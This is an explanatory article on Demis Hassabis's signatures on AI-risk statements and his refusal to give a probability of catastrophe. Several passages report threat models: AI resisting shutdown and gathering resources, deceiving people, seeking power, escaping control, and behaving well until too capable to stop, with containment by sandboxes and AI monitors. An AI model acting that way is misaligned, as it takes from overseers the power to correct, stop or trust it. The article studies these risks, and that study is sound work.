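# Demis Hassabis on AI catastrophe: what he has signed and why he gives no probability

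## Hassabis, open letters and the question of a number

Demis Hassabis is a London-born scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Two of the public documents he has signed concern the risks of AI in general. In January 2015 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter calling for more research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When interviewers ask him how likely a catastrophe is, he says the risk is "non-zero" and declines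 to give a figure.

### Career and current role

Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He played chess seriously as a child, worked in the video games industry in the 1990s and later wrote a dissertation on memory and imagination, showing that patients with damage to the hippocampus lose the ability to picture new scenes as well as to recall old ones. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. The plan he took to investors was to solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else". In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he explained that the first step meant building artificial general intelligence, the technology whose dangers interviewers ask him about.

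Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind. Hassabis had a higher offer from Meta, but he told Fortune that he thought Google's computing power would get him to his goal sooner (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026). Two systems then made the laboratory famous. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold, the work behind the Nobel Prize, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and DeepMind released its predictions for some 200 million proteins for free. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and named Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit. That unit builds the Gemini models, which makes it a frontier lab, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI systems.

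Hassabis signed the 2023 statement as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he no longer holds. On 5 August 2026 he and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff of the change in messages that the company published as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory as senior vice president. In October The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) gave Hassabis's new title correctly, but on 1 December a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), still called him chief executive.

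Accounts of why he moved differ in emphasis. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put the reshuffle in the context of months of delay to a flagship Gemini model and the loss of senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both may be true. The new job also affects how to read his public statements. Pichai described it as a role devoted to shaping the future of AGI and noted how much time Hassabis already spent "engaging externally". Speaking about AI and its risks is now close to the centre of his work, which he does as an officer of a listed company with a large stake in the technology. The remark that 凤凰网 reported on 1 December is typical. Reposting a statement on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, he wrote that human oversight and adaptable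 safety standards were essential to managing the potential risks, but did not say how large those risks were.

### What the danger is supposed to be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) gives roughly the everyday meaning, a stage at which computers show intelligence comparable to that of humans across a broad range of tasks. Hassabis's definition is stricter. In *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that AGI is a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He chose this definition because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, he proposed testing whether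 a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. Others in the industry use the term for a machine that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. Such a machine could arrive years before one that passes the Einstein test, so two people who both speak of "the risk from AGI" may be thinking of different machines and different decades.

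Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The 2023 statement does not contain the word "human", and The Independent's *AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn* remarked at the time that the signatories had not made clear what might become extinct. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, removed most of the doubt when he wrote of "serious risks of human extinction" in an email quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

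Catastrophe includes extinction, but also cases in which people survive and permanently lose control of AI systems, and cases in which someone uses AI to kill on a very large scale. Hassabis told Perrigo that he worries about "bad actors", from individuals up to rogue nations, who turn the technology to harmful ends, and about the difficulty of keeping control of systems that become more autonomous and begin to improve themselves. Neither has to end in extinction. For example, a group that used AI to design a toxin might kill a great many people and leave most of humanity alive.

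The distinction makes a large difference to any number. Since every extinction is a catastrophe and many catastrophes are not extinctions, the probability of extinction can never be higher than the probability of catastrophe:

P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe)

Someone might put the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of a permanent loss of control that people survive at 4%, and the chance of mass-casualty misuse without either of those outcomes at 10%. This person should answer 1% when asked about extinction and 15% when asked about catastrophe, which includes all three outcomes. The answer also depends on the deadline, because the chance that something happens by 2035 cannot exceed the chance that it happens by 2100.

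### p(doom) and subjective probability

Most people who discuss AI risk in public skip these distinctions and ask for a person's "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI brings about disaster. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen and colleagues (2026), defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* defines it as the probability of an "existential catastrophe", which writers on the subject usually take to include a future in which humans survive but have lost any say in it. Neither definition specifies a date. Interviewers rarely say which definition they mean, and their guests rarely ask.

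Some people still estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI and who signed both documents, has put it at 10% to 20%. He has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) prints that remark directly below his estimate.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not any frequency data exist. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the share of similar houses that caught fire in the past. Statisticians call such a set of similar past cases a reference class. There is no reference class for AGI, because nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built it.

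Doctors give such numbers too. Suppose a patient has an illness so rare that medical journals describe only a handful of cases, none in anyone of the patient's age, and asks about the chance of a full recovery. With no table to consult, the doctor reasons from how the illness damages the body, what happens in related diseases and how the patient has responded so far, and she says "about 70%". A colleague with the same file might say 50%, and the patient's recovery would not prove either of them wrong. The figure still helps a patient decide on a risky operation, since "recovery is possible" would fit a 5% chance as well as a 95% one. Another good doctor, more cautious, might refuse to give a figure. She could tell the patient that with so few cases any percentage would sound more certain than it is, and explain what could go wrong and what to watch for.

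A common way to define a subjective probability is as the fair price of a bet. If a doctor's probability that a patient will recover is 0.7, she should pay at most 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient recovers, provided she cares only about the money. This method doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

### A signature and an answer as evidence

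What Hassabis believes about the risk has to be worked out from two sorts of record, and they have different faults.

An open letter is a text that an organiser writes or commissions, addresses to the public and circulates for signature. Signatories must accept the whole text, even if they would have chosen weaker wording. The organisers check little besides identity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, a staff review and, for some names, direct contact with the signatory. These checks establish who signed but not why, and people with very different beliefs can sign the same letter. The signatories of the 2015 letter include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who thinks that fear is badly mistaken.

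Signatures do have strengths as evidence, though. The wording is fixed, and the signatory had time to read it and could have declined to sign. Hassabis must also have expected his name to attract attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named him in its opening sentence as a leader of a major AI laboratory, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* singled him out as one of three chief executives among more than 350 signatories.

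In an interview, speakers can explain in their own words how strongly they hold a view, why they hold it and what second thoughts they have, which they cannot do with a signature. But their answers are unscripted and depend heavily on the questions. When Perrigo asked Hassabis for the worst-case scenario, he replied with the two challenges of misuse and control. Perrigo objected that this was not a worst-case scenario and asked again, and only then did Hassabis speak of systems that find toxins instead of cures. A reader who had only the first reply would think his views milder, and a third question might have drawn an even darker answer. The published text may also differ from what was said, because TIME condensed and edited that interview for clarity, and the transcript of the Stanford event was generated automatically, with a warning that it may contain errors.

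A person's behaviour is evidence of a belief only so far as they would have behaved differently without it. If Hassabis would have signed the 2023 statement whether he put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in five, nobody can tell from his signature which figure is closer to his view. The same goes for declining to give a probability, since someone may decline because they have no estimate or because they have an alarming one and a reason to keep it private.

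### The puzzle and three readings of it

In 2023 Hassabis signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war as a global priority. One would expect a signatory to have some idea of how large the risk is, if only to within a factor of ten, since a one-in-a-billion danger would hardly belong beside nuclear war. But Hassabis puts the probability only at "non-zero", which is as true of one chance in a million as of nine in ten. He told Perrigo that researchers do not yet know enough to quantify the risk of AI systems escaping human control, though in the same answer he called that risk "significant". It may be consistent to rank the danger with the worst that governments plan for while holding that nobody can yet measure it, but it is not obvious how.

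Hassabis may decline to give a number because nobody knows enough to produce a meaningful one. Less charitably, he may be withholding a working estimate that guides his own decisions and that the public has an interest in hearing. It is also possible that his signatures committed him to so little that they give no reason to expect a number from him.

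## What the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement say, and why he signed

How much Hassabis committed to depends on the exact wording of what he signed. The 2015 letter calls for research and mentions danger in only a few words. The 2023 statement is a single sentence that names the risk of extinction but gives no estimate of its likelihood and no plan for preventing it.

### The 2015 letter and its attached document

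The letter, which the Future of Life Institute still hosts, has four paragraphs, most of them about success. It begins with recent progress in fields such as speech recognition and driverless vehicles, and argues that commercial rewards would attract more money and speed up the work. The benefits, it says, could be huge and could even include an end to disease and poverty. The letter refers to danger once, when it says researchers should learn how to reap these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which it does not describe. It then recommends more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control.

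Loss of control does come up in the research-priorities document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote the first version. About half of it deals with near-term matters such as unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The rest concerns machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and includes an argument that they could be hard to control. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot finish the task if it is off. It also has a reason to gather information and other resources, which help with almost any task. The system could then resist engineers who later wanted to shut it down or give it a new purpose. The document recommends research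 on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such changes.

The drafters also quoted a Stanford research programme on the worry that people might "one day lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences". In the same passage, the programme asked whether such outcomes are possible. The drafters included the findings of an earlier panel of AI scientists, who were mostly sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement that might produce such machines. The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the document. A signatory therefore agreed, at most, that loss of control was worth studying, and could have thought it likely or close to impossible.

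The document says that the probability of researchers building AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against a fire that will probably never happen. This probability is easy to mistake for the chance that such AI leads to disaster. As an example of experts being too sure that a technology will never arrive, the document cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

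Hassabis had more to do with the 2015 letter than most of its signatories, though less than some of the credits suggest. All three founders of DeepMind signed it. The attached document thanks him among seventeen people whose feedback the drafters had used, so he very likely read a draft, including the pages on control. He is also listed as an author of the version in the journal AI Magazine, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*. But the ten authors listed there are the first ten names on the institute's list of signatories, in the same order, so the editors probably took them from the top of that list.

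Sources disagree about when the letter came out. The institute's page now gives the date as 28 October 2015, which cannot be right, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had printed the full text nine months earlier, on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 researchers had already signed, including the three DeepMind founders. The attached document is dated 23 January because its authors kept revising it after the release. AI Magazine published its version in December.

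### The 2023 statement

The 2023 statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who fears a disaster may keep quiet if she believes she is alone, and a public list of names lets her see that others share her fear.

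The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them, and that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers showed the text first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI laboratories.

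The 2023 statement's signatories from Google DeepMind included Hassabis, Legg, the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo. Suleyman, who by then ran another company, also signed, so all three DeepMind founders signed both documents. So did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer. No leader of Meta signed it. LeCun, who led AI research there, had signed in 2015 but did not in 2023, which suggests how much the two texts differ.

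On the day the 2023 statement came out, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement left out details such as what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, and who should deal with them. The table lists what a signatory of each text affirmed.

| | 2015 letter | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Nothing, beyond the word "potential" | No figure, though the risk must be large enough to deserve priority |
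| Timescale | No date for any danger; useful research can start now | Nothing |
| Mechanism | Nothing in the letter; the attached document discusses systems that resist shutdown or gather resources | Nothing; "from AI" could cover both misuse and loss of control |
| Remedy | More research, in computer science and also in law, ethics and economics | "Mitigating" the risk, with no measure and no responsible body |

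The organisers have described the statement in stronger terms than the ones people signed. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release with the claim that the risk of extinction from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two dangers, whereas the signed sentence compares only the priority they deserve. The title has also changed from *Statement on AI Risk* to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, although the sentence is the same.

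### Why "global priority" fixes no probability

Whether a danger deserves priority depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much people can do about it. Let p be the probability that AI causes human extinction if nobody does more to prevent it, and L the number of people who would die. Let r be the share of the risk that some programme of safety work would remove. The expected benefit of the programme is then:

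expected lives saved = p × r × L

If L is 8 billion, roughly the world's population, someone who puts p at 20% and thinks the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk expects it to save 16 million lives. Someone who puts p at 1% but thinks it would remove a fifth of the risk expects it to save the same number. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of twenty, but they have equally good reason to sign. If a third person puts p at 90% but believes nothing can be done, r is zero, and calling the work a priority would make little sense.

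Signing does rule out very low estimates of p. A programme can at most eliminate a risk, so its expected benefit is never greater than p × L. If p is one in a billion, that is at most eight lives, which nobody would rank with nuclear war. If p is one in 100,000, it is at most 80,000 lives, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that ranks with nuclear war. The lowest estimate consistent with signing is even lower for those who count the future generations that extinction would prevent, because for them L is far larger than 8 billion.

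The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also gives little indication of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Pandemics have happened many times and a nuclear exchange between two states never has, but governments plan for both.

The signatories' estimates vary accordingly. Hinton's is 10% to 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. Ibrahim told Royle that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess (*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026).

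### Why Hassabis signed in 2023

Hassabis gave his fullest account of signing the 2023 statement to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*. *williamkiely's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant pages. Hassabis recalls that he "thought long and hard" before signing. He hesitated over the tone, and would have liked an extra sentence on how much good AI could do. The 2015 letter had several such sentences. He mentions no doubts to Mallaby about the word "extinction" or the comparison with nuclear war.

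Hassabis says he signed because he wanted "credible people to oppose the idea that there's no risk at all", and he had LeCun particularly in mind. By his account, LeCun was sure that there is a safe way to build AI and concluded that people will build it that way. Hassabis agrees that a safe way probably exists, but he replies that nobody yet knows what it is and that, even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop others from building AI the wrong way. In the same passage, he calls the risk non-zero and says nobody knows the percentage.

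He wanted the signatures to serve as a "retort". If a politician heard that LeCun saw no need for a debate on safety, someone could point out that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis thought one was needed. This is very close to the common knowledge that the organisers hoped to create. The same reason would apply at almost any probability of catastrophe, so although it explains his signature well, we can infer almost nothing from it about his estimate.

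He gave this account after the fact, and people tend to remember their motives as orderly. An earlier explanation dates from 10 July 2023, six weeks after the statement, when the host of the podcast Decoder asked him how he could sign such a warning and still compete to build the technology. In Podchaser's automatic transcript, he leaves several sentences unfinished, including "I don't think it's likely". He added that he did not know the timescale, that AI was then "nowhere near" posing such a danger, and that researchers should study it in the meantime. He did not want people to start thinking about the problem "on the eve" of its arrival, and he cited social media as a technology whose harms became clear some fifteen years too late. At that stage, he most wanted better tests of what advanced systems can do.

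The two explanations are compatible, since convincing people that the risk exists is a step towards getting the research done. It is hard to be certain what "it" refers to in the Decoder remark, because the sentence is broken, but the host had just asked about the statement, so Hassabis was most likely talking about extinction or something close to it. If so, he was willing to rank an event he thought unlikely alongside nuclear war.

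### The pause letter he refused

Two months before the 2023 statement, Hassabis refused to sign another open letter. The Future of Life Institute published it in March 2023 and asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Roose, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but few of them came from the leading laboratories. Bengio signed it, but Altman and Amodei, like Hassabis, did not.

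Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month halt "doesn't help". He argued that if only the signatories stopped, others would carry on, so the whole world, including China, would have to take part, and he asked who would monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which engineers kept improving chips and data centres. When it ended, a gifted programmer in a garage would own a computer as powerful as a whole data centre is today. Safety would then depend on "random actors", he said, whereas now there are only a few leading developers, who all know one another.

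The first of these objections is stronger as a forecast than as a criticism of the text. The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Hassabis evidently did not expect any of that to happen. The strength of his argument about chips depends on the length of the pause. It has some force against a ten-year pause, though a halt that long would also reduce demand for AI chips, which he assumed would keep improving as before. It has little force against the six-month pause that the letter called for.

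Hassabis turned down the March letter, which proposed a specific remedy he thought would fail, but signed the May statement, which proposed no remedy. His refusal in March isn't evidence that he thought the risk was small. Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) Mallaby puts at nearly 100%, also refused to sign the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little.

### Statements since 2023

Hassabis seems not to have signed any later collective statement on the dangers of AI in general. The pledge he had signed in 2018 concerned only autonomous weapons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, describes as AI that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and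 the public strongly supported their doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed the call, by the institute's count. Hassabis does not appear to be one of them, and he is not known to have explained why. His questions about China and monitoring would apply to an open-ended ban at least as much as to a six-month pause.

His absence from a July 2026 statement is more surprising. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. Amodei signed while running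 Anthropic, so chief executives could sign. Legg and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, also signed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on 28 July, when it had 867 named signatories. Hassabis was not among them. He could have been one of the 267 others who had signed anonymously, or he could have signed later, as Legg did, when the total rose to 1,386. But the website now displays twenty leading names, and his would almost certainly be there if he had signed openly.

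He had no obvious objection to the aim. Earlier that month, he, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces a passage of his essay proposing a standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named him in her comment as a leader who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. He may have preferred his own wording, or thought that the head of a Google division should not petition the US government alongside his staff. Later, in September 2026, he backed a proposal of Amodei's in his own post on X, writing that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder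 backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

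## What he answers when asked for a probability

Hassabis has talked publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2015, but interviewers seem to have started asking him for his p(doom) only in 2024. Before that, they mostly asked whether the danger was real and how soon it might arrive.

### A distant danger, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference and visited his rocket factory. There Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness might survive a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. According to *The control key* (2023), Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list, since machines could become superintelligent and surpass us. The remark was private, and the account dates from about a decade later. In it Hassabis gives no probability, but he puts AI beside events that could end civilisation, much as the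 2023 statement would.

His public remarks in 2015 were calmer. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) called AI safety and ethics "an important topic we should all be thinking about very seriously". In February 2015 DeepMind unveiled a program that had taught itself to play 49 old video games, which The Guardian's *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently* (2015) reported as a significant step towards true AI. Hassabis said we were "many, many decades away" from any technology "that we need to worry about", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*, an undated item that appears to come from the same weeks.

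He gave a fuller answer in the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis* in 2015, responding to warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He accepted that there were "valid concerns" and wanted people to debate them "decades before there's anything that's actually of any potential consequence", so that the answers would be ready well ahead of time.

Hassabis gave a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November 2015, and *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) describes the lecture and the questions that followed. An audience member raised Hawking's fear, asking whether we are all finished once the genie is out of the bottle. Hassabis replied that he had talked at length with Hawking, who he thought was "quite reassured" to hear how DeepMind was approaching the problem. He granted that there were big issues, but said that the problems of the moment were "much more prosaic"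 and that it was easy to get carried away with science-fiction scenarios many decades off.

All three of these answers are about timing. If dangerous AI is fifty years away, the chance that it causes a catastrophe in the next twenty is close to zero, but the chance that it eventually does could be anything. He could therefore tell reporters "many decades" within weeks of signing the 2015 letter without contradicting it, because the letter gave no date for any danger. These remarks also do not conflict with what he had told Musk. A listener in 2015 would probably have concluded that Hassabis considered the risk small, though he had said only that it was far off.

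By March 2018 he was attributing the uncertainty to human choices. After a screening of a documentary about AlphaGo at University College London, he said that AI would be among the most beneficial technologies ever but that "there are risks", as with other powerful technologies. He added that whether the outcome was good or bad "depends on how we as a society decide to deploy it" (AFP's *DeepMind boss admits 'risks' of AI* (2018)).

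His tone had hardened by November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Perrigo in the first of their two interviews. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

### The first requests for a number, 2023 and 2024

On Decoder in July 2023, Hassabis said "I don't think it's likely", probably referring to extinction. He also said he did not know the timescale, a clear change from 2015, when he had said "many decades".

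That October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, but that he was not in the "pessimistic" camp. That is hard to translate into a probability. Most people would call Hinton a pessimist, yet he puts the chance of disaster at only 10% to 20%. Someone who considers himself less pessimistic than Hinton might say 5% or one in ten thousand.

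Hassabis is first known to have been asked directly about his p(doom) in an interview with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton on their technology podcast, Hard Fork, in February 2024. The chapter list in Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024) includes "whats your p(doom) ?", and the discussion lasts about four and a half minutes. The best-known account of his answer is a listener's paraphrase, so it doesn't establish his exact words. According to that account, Hassabis was dismayed at the state of the debate and took the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a sign that nobody knows. He argued that it was nonsense to put a probability on something so transformative, but said he did know that the risk was non-zero and that people should debate and research it carefully before the eve of AGI. He wanted to be prepared even if the risk was relatively small.

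In the same paraphrase, he hoped to give a better answer in five years. He evidently thought his ignorance was temporary and that research could reduce it. But five years from February 2024 is early 2029, close to when he now expects AGI, so the better answer may not come much before AGI does.

He also spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that week. According to the same listener's notes, Patel asked what Hassabis would have to see to decide that a model was too dangerous to keep training. Hassabis thought such problems might come up in a few years but were not a concern yet. Someone who thinks existing systems pose little danger could hold almost any estimate of the danger from AGI.

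In August 2024 he appeared on Google DeepMind's podcast, hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry. According to another listener's notes, he contrasted very famous people who see no risk with Hinton, who sees a lot, and added "I'm in the middle". The probability this implies depends on whose estimates mark the extremes. The midpoint between LeCun, whose estimate is close to zero, and Hinton would be between 5% and 10%. If Yudkowsky, at nearly 100%, replaces Hinton, the midpoint is about 50%. Hassabis named Hinton, which suggests the lower range, but he may have been describing his temperament rather than a probability.

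He was more definite in that conversation about containing an AGI, which he said we do not know how to do. He said ordinary security measures and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, would be good enough for intermediate systems but not for one smarter than us. He expected better ideas to turn up by the time they were needed, including AI tools that monitor the next generation of AI.

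### What he told Mallaby

Hassabis's most revealing statements are in the interviews he gave Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*. The relevant passage is undated, but it comes after the 2023 statement, and his complaint that people in Silicon Valley were talking about crypto "not long ago" suggests it dates from 2023 or 2024.

When explaining why he signed, Hassabis said that there was a risk of catastrophe and that nobody had any idea of the percentage or the timescale. A little later he said, "I suspect the risk is significant, but I think it's going to go OK", on the condition that "we have the time to do it properly". He called himself a cautious optimist. He thought he was entitled to this judgement because he had lived with AI for decades, and said, "I've thought about it; I've felt it."

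In other interviews Hassabis says that nobody knows the risk. Here he says how large he believes it is, and that this belief comes from long experience and a kind of intuition. A subjective probability expresses this sort of belief as a number. His belief may be too vague to turn into a number with any confidence, and he told Mallaby in the same passage that "the honest position is that we don't know how dangerous this stuff is". But he does not regard every level of risk as equally plausible. If he did, he would have no reason to suspect that the risk was significant, or to think that things would probably go well.

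The word "significant" could mean that a catastrophe is fairly likely, or that it would be so terrible that even a small chance deserves a great deal of attention.

### The fullest answers, 2025

In April 2025 Perrigo asked Hassabis about likelihood without asking for a number. He described the worry that AI systems will seek power, deceive people and escape human control, and asked whether Hassabis saw this as "the default path" or "a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. Hassabis chose neither, replying that "the risks are unknown", since there were Turing Award winners on both sides, and that the right answer was probably "somewhere in the middle".

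Hassabis said that controlling AI systems might prove "way easier" than people had expected, and that there were some signs the most pessimistic forecasters had overstated the difficulty. But he said there was "still significant risk", which researchers should quantify and deal with ahead of time. He was talking only about loss of control, not misuse.

Three months later, Hassabis gave his longest fully transcribed answer to the p(doom) question on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Fridman called it a "ridiculous question" and defined p(doom) as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Taken literally, that includes a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, but Hassabis answered about AI. He said he had no number, because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he did not know how other people arrived at theirs. But he said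 the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he found "pretty sobering" in itself.

He then said he did not know what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. Some of the problems, he said, may turn out easier than researchers thought, and others harder. He was more confident that the stakes are huge in both directions. The possible benefits he named were an end to disease and energy shortages, followed by travel to the stars, and the risks were the "P-Doom scenarios". Given all this, he said, "the only rational, sensible approach is to proceed with cautious optimism".

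Uncertainty alone does not justify this last step. Someone just as unsure of the odds and as concerned about the stakes could decide to wait until researchers know more. Hassabis also said he would be "really worried for humanity" without AI, given climate change, ageing and limits on resources. His case for going ahead therefore depends on comparing the risk of building AI with the risk of doing without it, and he gave no figure for either.

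"Non-negligible" is stronger than "non-zero" because it means the risk is too large to ignore. In the research document attached to the 2015 letter, the word described only the chance that researchers would build such capable AI. Ten years later Hassabis applied it to the chance of disaster. He also thought the field probably needed to put ten times as much effort as it was making into defining and addressing the risks.

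Fridman then asked whether Hassabis worried more about people misusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis thought the two "operate over different timescales" and are equally important. He called the use of AI by bad actors "a huge risk", and said he had heard no clear solution for keeping powerful systems from them while leaving the systems open to everyone else. "Huge" is stronger than the "non-negligible" he had used for p(doom) a few minutes earlier, but it described misuse, much of which would fall far short of ending civilisation.

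In December 2025 Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Hassabis on stage in San Francisco. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported his view that some "catastrophic outcomes", such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems, were an immediate danger. "That's probably almost already happening now," he said, though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. Such attacks are a misuse of AI, not what most people mean by doom.

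The article does not mention p(doom), but TeamDay's summary of the same conversation, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, does. In the summary, Hassabis calls the risk "non-zero" and dismisses precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". A summary is weaker evidence than a transcript, but this one makes the Hard Fork paraphrase more believable because two people writing about different interviews used the same unusual word.

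He added, according to TeamDay, that if the risk is non-zero then "you must put significant resources and attention on that". Taken literally, this would apply to any risk, however small. There is a non-zero chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next month, and nobody thinks this calls for a major new programme. Hassabis seems to use "non-zero" to mean large enough to be worth the money, and he had told Fridman that the risk was "probably non-negligible".

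TeamDay also recorded a reason for optimism that Hassabis rarely gives elsewhere, which is that business customers want guarantees and will buy from the more responsible providers. That pressure might well discourage a company from selling an unreliable assistant, but it would offer much less protection against a system that behaves well until it is too capable to stop.

### Warnings without a probability, 2026

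Hassabis sounded more urgent in his 2026 interviews but was no more exact about the odds. In January, in a conversation with Amodei that the World Economic Forum released on its podcast Radio Davos, he said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory". In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", his term for the era that AGI will bring.

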